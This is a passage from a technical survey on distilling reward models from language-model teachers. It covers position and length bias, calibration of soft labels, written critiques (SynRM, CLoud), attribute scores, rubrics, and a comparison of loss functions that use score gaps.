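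Lee and colleagues average the probabilities, which is the common choice. But if position adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the log-odds are the right quantity to average. In this example they are 1.39 and 0.20, with an average of 0.79, which corresponds to a probability of 0.69. The two methods almost agree here, but for probabilities of 0.99 and 0.60, averaging the probabilities gives 0.795 and averaging the log-odds gives 0.92.

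An average also hides disagreement between the two calls. If the teacher gives A 0.55 in both orders, it has found a near tie. If it gives A 0.95 in one order and 0.15 in the other, it has mostly responded to position, but the average is still 0.55. Keeping both numbers lets the developer tell these cases apart.

The same correction applies to written scores. In *HRLAIF* (2024), Li, Xiao and colleagues averaged each answer's score over the two orders. When the teacher gives only a verdict, a developer can count contradictory verdicts as a draw, as Saito, Wataoka and colleagues did in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023).

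The size of the position bias depends on the teacher. In Lee and colleagues' experiments with 2023 models, the largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position in both orders on 18% of pairs, a smaller one on 21% and the smallest on 56%. When the largest model did this, it nearly always chose the first answer, while the two smaller ones nearly always chose the second. A developer therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that every teacher favours the same position.

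Newer models are still sensitive to order. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, read option probabilities from Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, and found that its accuracy on RM-Bench fell by 8.8 points without the order correction. Zhou and colleagues use their scoring prompt to instruct the teacher not to let the order affect its judgement, but such an instruction is much weaker than measuring the effect and averaging it out.

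### Prompts, reasoning and agreement with people

Lee and colleagues also tested which prompts brought PaLM 2's labels closest to human ones. They tried a short instruction, a detailed one like those human annotators receive, worked examples, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. To combine reasoning with a soft label, they had the model explain which answer was better, appended that explanation to the prompt, and read the probabilities of "1" and "2" as before. The table shows how often the largest model agreed with human labels, in percent.

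| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 76.1 | 67.8 | 69.4 |
| Short, with reasoning | 77.5 | 69.1 | 70.6 |
| Short, with two worked examples | 75.7 | 66.8 | 72.1 |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 78.0 | 67.8 | 70.1 |

No prompt improved agreement with human annotators by more than three points over the short one. Model size mattered far more. On summaries, agreement was 78.0% with the largest model and fell to 73.8% and 62.7% with the smaller ones. Lee and colleagues compare the 78% with an estimate that human annotators agree with each other on 73 to 77% of this dataset. This comparison favors the model, because they tested it only on summary pairs where the human annotator had been highly confident.

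A more basic limit for a developer who wants grades is that these figures measure how often the teacher agreed with the human verdict, but don't test the strength of its preference. Lee and colleagues converted each soft label to a verdict before making the comparison, so 0.51 and 0.99 counted the same.

Reasoning may even have made the strength worse. When Lee and colleagues trained reward models on summary labels, the one trained on labels from the short prompt matched 77.9% of held-out human preferences. Labels from the detailed prompt with reasoning agreed with people more often, but the reward model trained on them matched only 74.2%. One possible explanation, which Lee and colleagues did not test, is that reasoning pushes the probabilities toward 0 and 1, so the labels carry less information about close cases. However, human raters preferred the policy trained with the reward model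 from the reasoning labels.

Lee and colleagues averaged over 16 sampled explanations per pair, which should restore some gradation. Agreement fell from 78.0% to 76.2% at a low sampling temperature, where the text varies little, and to 72.8% at a high one. Four samples did about as well as sixteen. Lee and colleagues suggest that sampled explanations are worse than the single most probable one. This test also counted only the direction of the verdict, so the averages could have been better grades even though they picked the wrong side more often.

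### Scoring an answer the teacher has just edited

Refined pairs are hard to grade because the two answers are nearly the same. Zhou and colleagues report that when Qwen3-14B scored such a pair from scratch, it often gave the answers equal or almost equal scores. They replaced this with self-calibrated scoring, in which the teacher receives the rejected answer's earlier score and the whole record of its edit, including its explanation of what was wrong with the rejected answer. It then scores the edited answer on the same scale. In the Python example, with the rejected answer fixed at 2, the teacher might give the edited answer a 9.

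With Qwen3-14B as teacher, this raised the RewardBench average from 75.8 with fresh scoring to 78.7. Chat Hard rose by 11.2 points and Safety by 4.8, while Reasoning fell by 3.5. The RM-Bench average rose from 60.7 to 61.5.

In the ablation, the same student scored 75.7 on RewardBench with score gaps and no refined pairs. Refinement with fresh scores therefore added almost nothing with this teacher, and the whole gain of 3.0 points depended on how the teacher graded the edits. The number of pairs could be part of the reason. If the 3-point filter on refined pairs also applied to the fresh scores, it would have removed most of those pairs, so the two ways of scoring would also have differed in training set size.

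A teacher that has just explained a fault and rewritten the answer may also credit the rewrite with an improvement that isn't real, because the text in its context describes one. The teacher's known preference for its own writing could make this more likely. Saito and colleagues argue that this preference matters little in RLAIF, because the same model usually writes both answers. That argument does not cover refined pairs, where only the preferred answer contains the teacher's wording.

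The gain on RewardBench is evidence against the strongest version of the objection, that most of the credited improvements were imaginary, because a student trained on so many false labels would probably have done worse. But RewardBench scores don't depend on the size of the reward gap, so a teacher that rated real two-point improvements as six-point ones could mislead the student without lowering the student's score.

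Rewordings that leave the content unchanged should not score higher than the original, so they would test both the teacher and the student. On mathematics and code, a program could check whether each edit fixed the answer. Zhou and colleagues report neither test.

### Whether a 0.7 means 70%

A teacher is well calibrated if its probabilities match its success rate. Among the pairs to which it gives 0.7, the answer it favours should be the better one 70% of the time, as judged by people or an answer key. Calibration matters because a soft label sets the reward gap that the student is trained towards. With a label of $p$, the loss is lowest when the gap equals the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If the teacher gives 0.9 on pairs where it is right only 75% of the time, the student is trained towards a gap of 2.2 instead of 1.1.

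In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues found that the feedback model gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 when it reasoned in writing first. They clamped the probabilities to the range from 0.4 to 0.6, so that 0.98 became 0.6, and this worked better than leaving them unclamped. A label of 0.6 trains the student toward a gap of about 0.4 between its scores for the two responses, instead of an ever wider one. But clamping does not recover how much better one response is than the other. If nearly every probability starts out close to 0 or 1, nearly every clamped label is 0.4 or 0.6, and a pair with one much worse response gets the same label as a near tie.

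A fitted correction keeps the differences between pairs. Platt scaling, a standard method, multiplies the log-odds by a number $a$, adds a number $b$ and converts the result back to a probability:

$$p' = \sigma\!\left(a \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right).$$

The developer chooses $a$ and $b$ to fit a small set of labelled examples. For comparisons averaged over both orders, $b$ should be zero, because swapping the answers must turn $p'$ into $1-p'$. Only $a$ then needs to be fitted. For the teacher that gives 0.9 and is right 75% of the time, $a$ is 0.5, and a probability of 0.8 becomes 0.67.

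Agnihotri and Kapoor's *Calibrated Decision Rewards* applies this to single answers. Their judge receives a mathematics problem with an answer and chooses between "correct" and "incorrect". The judge is a version of Qwen3.8-27B with an extra trained layer that converts the model's internal state into a probability for each option. They average the probabilities over both orders of the options and then apply the two-number correction. As a control, they gave the original Qwen model the same questions and corrected its probabilities for the option letters in the same way. The fitted correction changed a 0.8 from the new judge to 0.71 and a 0.8 from the control to 0.55.

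Expected calibration error and the Brier score both measure the quality of a teacher's probability judgements. Expected calibration error is computed by grouping the judgements into bins by probability and averaging the gap between the stated probability and the actual success rate across the bins. A judge that gives every answer the overall success rate gets a perfect score of zero, even though it doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, penalizes this failure, so it is the better measure for comparing teachers.

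With 100 labels for the correction, the new judge had a Brier score of 0.184 on answers to questions with known solutions, and the control had 0.222. The control was not much better than always predicting the success rate of 47%, which would score about 0.25. On RM-Bench, an ordinary reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs did far better than either, scoring 0.079 against 0.160 for the new judge.

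A hundred labels were enough in these offline tests, but the reinforcement learning runs used 1,024. In those runs, the judge directly supplied the reward for training a small policy on mathematics problems. Its calibration error on the policy's own answers was 0.074, against 0.141 for the control. The policy's accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with the new judge and to 75.5% with the control. Each figure comes from one training run, and the difference between the two judges is within the noise. The new judge was clearly better calibrated, but Agnihotri and Kapoor have not shown that better calibration leads to a better policy. They did not use the judge to label data for a reward model. Both work for FuturixAI, which built the judge.

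On problems that the policy usually got wrong, the judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. On code, answers it rated above 0.9 were right only 74% of the time. The correction fitted on mathematics reduced the new judge's error in four other domains but increased the control's error in all four. Refitting on 100 code examples lowered the calibration error on code from 0.142 to 0.090. A developer should check calibration separately on each kind of task, and again on hard prompts. A hundred labels are enough to fit one or two parameters, but too few to check calibration at every level of confidence. If 30 of them fall near 0.7, the measured success rate has a standard error of about eight percentage points.

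### Ties, coarse scores and long answers

With whole-number scores, the gap between two answers' scores takes only a few values and is often zero. A zero gap can mean that the answers are equally good, the scale is too coarse to show the difference, or the teacher cannot distinguish them. Averaging scores over both orders of the answers adds half-points, and using expected scores separates many of the remaining ties.

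How to handle the remaining ties depends on their cause. Li and colleagues asked ChatGPT to grade answers to mathematics and multiple-choice questions. They did not trust it to rank wrong answers, so they treated any two as tied and left those pairs out of the loss. CROME's tie loss, which pulls the two rewards together, makes sense only when the developer knows that the answers are equally good. If the teacher cannot tell which answer is better, leaving the pair out is safer.

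Length bias is harder to see, because longer answers are often better. Saito and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers by one small model to three creative-writing prompts, and when the answers differed enough in length, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer one. In a dataset of human preferences, GPT-4 often agreed with people when they had chosen the longer answer, but much less often when they had chosen the shorter one. They used this difference to measure the bias, and GPT-4 scored 0.328 and the older GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. The people in this dataset also tended to choose longer answers, but less strongly than GPT-4 did.

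Any developer with some human labels can run the same check by splitting the pairs according to whether people chose the longer answer. The calibration step could then correct for length by including the difference in length as a second term next to the log-odds. This would fix only part of the problem, since Saito and colleagues found that the effect of length varied from prompt to prompt. The wording of the prompt is also worth checking, because Zhou and colleagues ask the teacher to rate the level of detail, which seems likely to favour longer answers.

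The student can end up far more biased toward longer answers than its teacher. EvalBiasBench, which tests for particular biases, includes pairs in which the longer answer is worse. Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-4o got 44.1% of these right and Qwen3-14B 47.1%, while the plain Bradley-Terry students that learned from them got 5.9% and 11.8%. The full RM-Distiller method raised the students' scores to 17.7% and 29.4%. The percentages fit a set of only 34 pairs. At that size, the teachers' scores are consistent with guessing, but the plain students' scores are too low to be. Most of the students' bias probably came from training pairs in which length happened to predict the label, and better grades from the teacher would not remove it.

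Li and colleagues found that ChatGPT's preference for detailed, well-presented answers made its labels least accurate where correctness mattered most. When people checked samples of the labels, 78% were right for open questions, 56% for mathematics and 48% for multiple choice, even though ChatGPT had reasoned before judging and its judgements had been averaged over both orders of the answers. The researchers then had it compare each final answer with a known solution before judging anything else, and accuracy rose to 80% for mathematics and 82% for multiple choice. Current teachers solve such problems far better than the ChatGPT of that time, but they can still make the same mistake on any question they cannot answer themselves. When a known solution or a program can show which answer is right, the developer should label that answer as the better one and have the teacher grade only the pairs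 in which both answers are correct.

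## Written critiques and attribute scores as training signals

A score gap of 7 between the answers `L[-1]` and `L[0]` measures how much better `L[-1]` is, but not why. A teacher can give the reason in a written critique ("index 0 returns the first element") or through separate scores for attributes such as correctness and verbosity.

### SynRM: scoring an answer with the teacher's critique attached

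Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, add the critique to the student's input. Later papers call their method SynRM. It has four steps:

1. The teacher reads the prompt and one answer, without the other answer or the label, and writes a short paragraph on how helpful and correct the answer is.
2. The developer appends the critique to the answer, and does the same for the other answer in the pair.
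3. The student trains on the extended pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, plus a margin for the strength of the human preference.
4. When the student is in use, the same teacher critiques every new answer before the student scores it.

The last step is the expensive one because it calls the teacher for every scored answer, which brings back the price and delay that distillation is supposed to avoid.

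Ye and colleagues trained reward models from three starting models on 5,000 human-labelled pairs, with critiques written by six other models. Critiques helped most when the starting model was weak and the critic was strong. With GPT-4 Turbo as critic, they report RewardBench gains of 16 points for a student built on LLaMA2-7B and 14 points for one built on a 35-billion-parameter base model from Cohere. The section scores they list imply smaller gains. The LLaMA student gains 8 points if sections are weighted equally and 12 if they are weighted by number of pairs, while the larger student gains about 12 either way. The third starting model, Command R, is a version of the Cohere model already trained on preference data. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques barely changed its average score, and critiques from the other five models lowered it.

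By one estimate, a high-quality critique is worth about 40 ordinary preference pairs. The estimate comes from a student trained on 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques, which outscored one trained on 200,000 pairs without critiques. But the first student also saw GPT-4 Turbo's critique of every test answer, so the ratio reflects both faster learning and help during the test. With critiques from Command R+, a weaker model, most of the advantage had disappeared by 200,000 pairs.

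Ye and colleagues argue that critiques do more than pass on the teacher's judgement. As evidence, they report that the teacher, Command R+, got only 6.7% of the Reasoning pairs right when it scored each answer from 0 to 10, far below their students. However, they counted tied scores as wrong. A result so far below 50% probably reflects ties more than bad judgement, so it is poor evidence that the students surpassed their teacher.

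### CLoud: a student that writes its own critiques

*Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) presents CLoud, a method that removes the teacher from the scoring stage by training the student to write a critique and then use it to score the answer.

1. The teacher writes a critique of each answer in the training pairs.
2. The student learns to reproduce these critiques, as in ordinary language-model training.
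3. The student writes its own critiques of the same answers, and these replace the teacher's.
4. The developer adds a layer that outputs a reward, and trains the student to score answers and to keep writing critiques.

The loss in the last step is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w,\hat c_w) - r(x,y_l,\hat c_l)\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{critique}},$$

where $\hat c_w$ and $\hat c_l$ are the student's own critiques, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{critique}}$ is the negative log-probability of their text, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Step 3 is there because the student will have only its own critiques to go on once the teacher is gone. A scoring layer trained on the teacher's better critiques would learn to trust text of a quality that it never sees again.

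Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote both answers in each pair, and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct supplied the preferences and critiques. Ankner and colleagues compared CLoud with ordinary reward models trained on the same pairs, using two random seeds for each model. CLoud scored 4.65 points higher on RewardBench with an 8B student and 5.84 points higher with a 70B one. They also used each reward model to pick the best of sixteen answers to difficult user prompts. CLoud's win rate against a fixed opponent was 1.84 points higher than the ordinary model's at 8B and 0.89 points higher at 70B, so only a small part of the RewardBench gain carried over.

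Skipping step 3 lowered the RewardBench average by 5.60 points at 8B and 3.03 at 70B. At 8B, the drop is larger than the method's gain, so a CLoud student trained only on the teacher's critiques would have scored about a point below the ordinary reward model.

CLoud has to generate extra text on the developer's own machines. If each critique is 100 tokens long, the student must generate about 205,000 tokens for a batch of 2,048 answers, producing the tokens within each critique one at a time. Ankner and colleagues also sampled up to sixteen critiques per answer and averaged the rewards. Sixteen critiques per answer would raise the total to 3.3 million tokens. Averaging improved accuracy only on Reasoning, by at most 0.70 points, and consistently only for the shortest answers.

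### Both methods on a three-billion-parameter student

Zhou and colleagues tested SynRM and CLoud on the small student from RM-Distiller. The table gives RewardBench results from the unlabelled scenario and shows the Reasoning section separately.

| Method | Critique at test time | Average, GPT-4o as teacher | Average, Qwen3-14B as teacher | Reasoning, GPT-4o | Reasoning, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
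| Binary labels | None | 70.3 | 71.8 | 81.0 | 83.5 |
| SynRM | Teacher's | 75.4 | 78.0 | 79.1 | 91.1 |
| CLoud | Student's | 64.2 | 68.1 | 63.6 | 67.5 |

The comparison favours SynRM, because its student reads the teacher's critique of every test answer while the other two students get no input from the teacher at test time. A developer who can afford those teacher calls may also do better to have the teacher judge the answers directly. When Zhou and colleagues tested the teachers this way on the benchmark, GPT-4o scored 82.4 and Qwen3-14B 83.9, about seven and six points respectively above the SynRM students that read their critiques. Some of this difference may arise because the teacher judges both answers together, whereas each critique covers only one. A fairer test of SynRM as a training signal would withhold the critiques at test time, or give the binary-label student the teacher's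 score as an extra input.

CLoud's result is harder to explain, since it did worse than using no critiques. It fell 16 to 17 points behind binary labels on Reasoning, which accounts for most of its loss with GPT-4o as teacher and all of its loss with Qwen3-14B. A student of this size may be unable to find the error in a program or a proof. It got only 42.7% of the Reasoning pairs right when used as a judge without further training. If the student writes that a faulty solution is correct, the scoring layer receives a false statement as input, which can be worse than receiving no critique.

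Differences in how the two groups ran CLoud may also have contributed. Ankner and colleagues asked their teacher for detailed, step-by-step feedback. Zhou and colleagues used SynRM's prompt for both methods, which asks for one short paragraph and so leaves a small model little room to check a calculation. They also describe CLoud as a two-stage process, fine-tuning on the teacher's critiques and then adding the reward layer, and do not mention replacing those critiques with the student's own. If they left out that step, the penalty at 3B could easily exceed the 5.60 points at 8B. Ankner and colleagues also searched for the best learning rate, number of epochs and $\lambda$ for their students, and CLoud may need such a search more than a method with one loss. None of these explanations has been tested directly.

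CLoud slightly outperformed an ordinary reward model when the student was much larger. In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with each method on the same pairs. The ordinary reward model scored 86.4 on RewardBench, SynRM 87.3 and CLoud 87.6. This fits the idea that a student must be capable enough to benefit from its own critiques, but the gains are only about a point, and the two studies differ in data as well as student size.

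Yu and colleagues' own method, Critic-RM, uses no teacher and scored 89.6 or 90.5, depending on the variant. The model writes ten critiques of each answer, each with a score from 1 to 10, and a pair stays in the training set only if the preferred answer has the higher average score. The model then ranks or summarises the surviving critiques to produce better ones. Training starts with critique writing alone and shifts towards reward prediction in the second epoch. Removing the filter lowered accuracy, especially on Chat Hard. The same filter would suit a teacher's critiques, since critiques that score the rejected answer above the preferred one are probably wrong about something.

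### Separate scores for separate attributes

A critique is hard to feed into a loss except as text. Attribute scores are already numbers. The developer asks for a score on each of $K$ attributes, gives the student $K$ outputs instead of one, and trains it to minimise

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(r_k(x,y) - s_k(x,y)\big)^2,$$

where $s_k$ is the score for attribute $k$ and $r_k$ is the student's prediction. Reinforcement learning still needs a single reward, so the developer combines the outputs, usually as a weighted sum $r = \sum_k w_k r_k$.

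Suppose the attributes are correctness and detail, and a user wants a line of Python to paste into a program. An answer of just `L[-1]` gets 9 for correctness and 3 for detail. A long explanation with a small mistake in its code gets 7 for correctness and 9 for detail.

| Weights (correctness, detail) | Bare code | Long explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 7.8 | 7.4 |

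This user is better off with the bare code, so the second set of weights is right. Now suppose a beginner asks how list indexing works, and the two answers get the same four scores as before. The beginner needs the explanation, so the first set is right. No fixed weights can rank both pairs correctly, because the same scores always produce the same rewards. The student may have learned both attributes perfectly and still misrank the answers to one of the prompts.

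A weighted sum also lets a high score on one attribute offset a low score on another. With weights of 0.8 for correctness and 0.2 for detail, four extra points of detail make up for one lost point of correctness, and detail may be much easier for a policy to add. Setting a minimum for correctness would prevent this. The developer could also compute the weights from the prompt, but this would add parameters to fit and make the reward harder to inspect.

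Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, used attribute scores in training without having to weight them afterwards. Their method, SMORM, gives one network two output layers, one for a Bradley-Terry reward and one for the attributes, and trains it on the sum of the two losses. They trained a two-billion-parameter model on the Skywork preference pairs and on HelpSteer2, a dataset with ratings for attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. To test it, they used the reward to pick the best of up to 405 answers to prompts unlike the training data, then scored the picks with a larger reward model.

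Training the Bradley-Terry and attribute models separately and combining their scores led to worse picks than using the Bradley-Terry model alone, because the attribute model was weak and made the combined score less reliable. Training a shared network with both outputs beat all the baselines. The Bradley-Terry output did about as well by itself as when averaged with the attribute scores, which suggests that training on the attributes helped by changing what the shared network represents. A developer can then discard the attribute outputs after training and doesn't need to choose weights for them.

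Zhang and colleagues support this with a theorem. If the two kinds of score are positively related, then after training

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(x,y) \;\ge\; c\, r_{\text{BT}}(x,y) - \varepsilon,$$

so an answer with a high Bradley-Terry reward cannot have a very low attribute average. The guarantee is loose. The assumptions allow $c$ to be zero, and a floor under each average does not put two answers in the right order. The experiment is the better evidence, though its yardstick is another reward model, which may share some of the same biases. HelpSteer2's ratings also come from people. Zhang and colleagues regard attribute scores from language models as lower in quality, so the gain may be smaller with a teacher.

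RM-Distiller's comparison does not settle this. Zhou and colleagues include SteerLM, an attribute-based method, but they reduce it to regression on one overall score.

### Rubrics written for each prompt

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging answers to a particular prompt, rather than a fixed set of attributes used for every prompt. For the Python user, the criteria might be that the code returns the last element and that the answer is ready to paste. For the beginner, they might include an explanation of why counting starts at zero.

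*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the most fully documented of the recent studies that train reward models on rubrics, or lists of criteria. It gives a language model a prompt, two or more answers and their order of preference, and asks for criteria that explain the order. These include hard rules, which the prompt states outright, and principles, which cover qualities such as sound reasoning. The same model then judges the answers using the rubric, and a pair enters the training set only if the verdict matches the original label. Two student models are trained on this data. One writes a rubric from the prompt alone, and the other uses the rubric to pick the better of two answers.

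With Qwen3-8B as the base for both students, the system averaged 70.1% over ten test categories. The best earlier judge of similar size averaged 61.7%, and Qwen3-8B without this training averaged 57.7% when prompted to write a rubric and then judge. A majority vote over five sampled judgements raised the trained system's average to 73.0%. Half of its gain over the untrained model comes from two categories of RewardBench 2, one on following precise instructions and one on staying on topic. The earlier judges had their own base models and training data, and the untrained model had not learned from any preference pairs, so neither comparison isolates the value of the rubrics.

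On the chat portion of RM-Bench, the training added only 1.8 points. One reason could be that the teacher is given the preference label when it writes the rubric. If the preferred answer is longer, the teacher can list thoroughness as a criterion, and the filter will accept that criterion because it reproduces the label. The student would then learn a style bias in the pairs from the rubric.

*CDRRM* (2026) comes closer to combining rubrics with critiques. The teacher also writes a justification for each preference based on the rubric, and the judge learns to produce the justification before its verdict. But a rubric from a weak writer can hurt the judge, as CLoud's critiques may have done at 3B. *C2* (2026) reports that a model judged less accurately when it used rubrics it had written itself. It therefore trains the judge on both helpful and deliberately misleading rubrics. Qwen3-8B trained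 this way averaged 78.5%, about the same as a judge given rubrics from a model four times its size.

The OpenRubrics judge gives a verdict on a pair of answers, but reinforcement learning usually needs a number for each answer. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) addresses this by training a judge that scores each answer separately against the rubric and is rewarded for scoring the preferred answer higher. Here too, the criteria have to be combined into one score. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which uses rubrics to train policies directly, compares combining the criteria explicitly with letting the judge weigh them implicitly, and leaves learned weights to future work. Rubrics need to be generated less often than critiques, because a rubric depends only on the prompt and can be used for every answer to it, although the judge must still read each answer.

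## Loss functions that use the size of the preference

Training losses differ in how they use the teacher's grades. In the Python example, the teacher gave 9 and 2 to one pair of answers and 9 and 8 to the other. A loss can use the score gaps of 7 and 1 as targets, so that the student learns a large reward gap for the first pair and a small one for the second. It can also use them only to push the rewards apart more strongly for the first pair, but then nothing stops the reward gap for the nearly tied second pair from growing.

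In the formulas below, $\Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$ is the student's reward gap and $g = s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)$ is the teacher's score gap.

### Five losses

The table lists the plain Bradley-Terry loss and five alternatives. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the reward gap grows. Training reduces the loss, so it widens the gap when the gradient is negative and narrows it when the gradient is positive. The larger the gradient's magnitude, the stronger this effect.

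| Loss | Formula | Gradient with respect to $\Delta$ | Best-fitting reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | $-\sigma(-\Delta)$ | Unlimited |
| Bradley-Terry with margin $m$ | $-\log\sigma(\Delta-m)$ | $-\sigma(m-\Delta)$ | Unlimited |
| Bradley-Terry with weight $w$ | $-w\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | $-w\,\sigma(-\Delta)$ | Unlimited |
| Cross-entropy on soft label $p$ | $-p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$ | $\sigma(\Delta)-p$ | $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ |
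| Squared error on the gap | $(\Delta-g)^2$ | $2(\Delta-g)$ | $g$ |
| Squared error on each answer | $(r_w-s_w)^2+(r_l-s_l)^2$ | $\Delta-g$ | $g$ |

**Margin.** Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) subtracted a margin from the reward gap in *Llama 2*, with a larger margin for a stronger human preference. The same formula works with a teacher's scores. In Lambert's example, the preferred answer scores 5 and the other scores 2, so the margin is 3.

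Weighting multiplies a pair's loss by the strength of the preference, so giving a pair a weight of 3 is like putting three copies of it in the training set. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces this method to work on the HelpSteer2 dataset, which used weights of 3, 2 and 1. In the literature, "margin loss" can mean either this method or the one that subtracts the strength, and *Beyond Binary Preferences* writes the strength as $m$ in both formulas, so readers have to check whether a paper subtracts it or multiplies by it.

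A **soft-label** loss trains the student to match a probability. The LSAM method derives that probability from scores, and the version that Zhou and colleagues tested uses $p=\sigma(g)$, so the best-fitting reward gap is $g$. A soft label of 0.5 gives the same loss that CROME uses for ties.

Zhou and colleagues use **squared error on the gap** as the loss in RM-Distiller. They call it margin-aware regression, which gives "margin" a third meaning.

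**Squared error on each answer.** This is the SteerLM-style loss, reduced to a single overall score. The student predicts the teacher's score for each answer separately, so the method doesn't need pairs at all. When the answers do come in pairs, the loss splits into two parts:

$$(r_w-s_w)^2+(r_l-s_l)^2 \;=\; \tfrac12(\Delta-g)^2 \;+\; 2(\bar r-\bar s)^2,$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of the two rewards and $\bar s$ the average of the two scores. Half of the squared error on the gap is still there, together with a penalty that ties the average reward to the average score. The other losses in the table leave that average free, since they depend only on $\Delta$. Fixing it can make a reward of 8 mean the same thing for every prompt, if the teacher scores consistently. But the student also has to learn which prompts tend to get high scores, and that knowledge does not help it rank two answers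 to the same prompt.

### One reward gap and two score gaps

Suppose the student's reward gap is 2 on each of two pairs, and the teacher's score gap is 1 on the first pair and 6 on the second. The margin and the weight both equal the score gap. The soft label is the sigmoid of the score gap, which is 0.73 for the first pair and 0.9975 for the second.

| Loss | Gradient, score gap 1 | Gradient, score gap 6 |
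|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Margin | −0.27 | −0.98 |
| Weight | −0.12 | −0.72 |
| Soft label | +0.15 | −0.12 |
| Squared error on the gap | +2 | −8 |
| Squared error on each answer | +1 | −4 |

When the teacher's score gap is 6, the student's reward gap is too small, and every loss widens it. When the score gap is 1, the student's reward gap is too large. Soft labels and both kinds of squared error narrow it, but the three Bradley-Terry losses keep widening it, and the margin loss pushes more than twice as hard as the plain loss.

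A loss with a margin or a weight never narrows the gap on a pair, because its gradient with respect to $\Delta$ is negative at every value of $\Delta$. Zhou and colleagues describe the margin as a lower bound, but the loss keeps widening the reward gap after the gap reaches the margin. The size of the gradient is still 0.5 at that point, and it drops below 0.05 only when the gap exceeds the margin by about 3. Since the gradient shrinks as the gap grows and training runs are finite, pairs with larger margins tend to end up with larger gaps, but the loss sets no upper limit on the gap for near ties.

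A negative margin weakens the pull toward the human-preferred response but does not reverse it. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same human preferences and used their average reward gap on each pair as its margin. The average was negative on about a quarter of the training pairs, which means that the models on average favored the response the human label rejected. For one such pair, on how to study for a test, it was −5.86. If the student starts that pair with equal rewards, the pull is 0.003 instead of the usual 0.5, which effectively removes the pair from training. Wang and colleagues' printed formula places the margin outside the sigmoid, where it would have no effect on the gradient. This is presumably a misprint, since they say they are following the Llama 2 method.

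### Same target, different pull

Cross-entropy on soft labels and squared error on the gap have the same optimum when $p=\sigma(g)$, but they care about different pairs. Close to the optimum, the soft-label loss exceeds its minimum by approximately

$$\tfrac12\,p(1-p)\,(\Delta-g)^2.$$

This is a squared error multiplied by $\tfrac12 p(1-p)$, which is about 80 times larger for a score gap of 1 than for a score gap of 6. If the student's reward gap is 5 and the teacher's score gap is 6, the gradient is −0.004 with the soft label and −2 with squared error. Soft labels therefore train the student to be precise about near ties but put little weight on whether a bad answer is 5 or 8 points worse, whereas squared error penalizes an error of a given size equally at every score gap.

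The difference is also visible at the start of training, when the rewards are about equal. With squared error, the gradient for a pair with a score gap of 6 is six times as large as for a pair with a score gap of 1. With soft labels, it is about twice as large. These ratios matter more than the absolute sizes because Zhou and colleagues trained with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. Multiplying the whole loss by ten would therefore change little. The choice of loss mainly affects how much each pair in the batch contributes to the update.

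*Beyond RLHF* (2025) argues for cross-entropy on statistical grounds. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the natural way to copy a reward model is to match the preference probabilities it implies. The paper argues that squared error has no such derivation and that there is no clear reason to prefer it to, for example, absolute error. Its experiments train a policy, not a reward model. They compare REBEL, which uses squared error to fit the policy's log-probabilities to the differences between a reward model's scores, with a proposed alternative that uses cross-entropy. With a policy of 2.8 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones 73.8% of the time after training with cross-entropy and 71.0% after training with squared error. With 6.9 billion parameters, the figures were 83.9% and 82.5%. These results are only mild support for cross-entropy,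 because the differences are one to two times the standard deviation over three training runs and the methods also differ in how they keep the policy close to its starting point.

The argument also carries over poorly to a teacher that writes scores. The reward model in *Beyond RLHF* came from Bradley-Terry training, so the gaps between its scores estimate log-odds. When a language model gives two answers a 9 and a 3, the gap is not an estimate of log-odds. Squared error still has a statistical justification in that case, because minimizing it is maximum-likelihood estimation if each recorded gap equals the true gap plus normally distributed noise with constant variance. But for whole-number scores on a ten-point scale, the noise is not obviously normal or constant in variance.

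### The scale of the scores

Using $\sigma(g)$ as the soft label treats the score gap $g$ as log-odds. A gap of 6 then means 99.75% certainty that the preferred answer is better, or one mistake in about 400 such pairs, and few teachers are that reliable. Small gaps have the same problem. The two correct Python answers, scored 9 and 8, get a soft label of 0.73, but the careful judge from the start gave the preferred one only a 55% chance of being better.

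Dividing the score gap by a constant $\tau$ fixes much of this:

$$p = \sigma(g/\tau).$$

A developer can choose $\tau$ from a small set of human labels. Suppose people agree with the teacher on 58% of pairs with a score gap of 1 and on 90% of pairs with a score gap of 6. The log-odds are 0.32 and 2.20, which is roughly a third per point in both cases. Setting $\tau$ to 3 gives soft labels of 0.58 and 0.88. This method is Platt scaling without the constant term, applied to a score gap instead of a probability.

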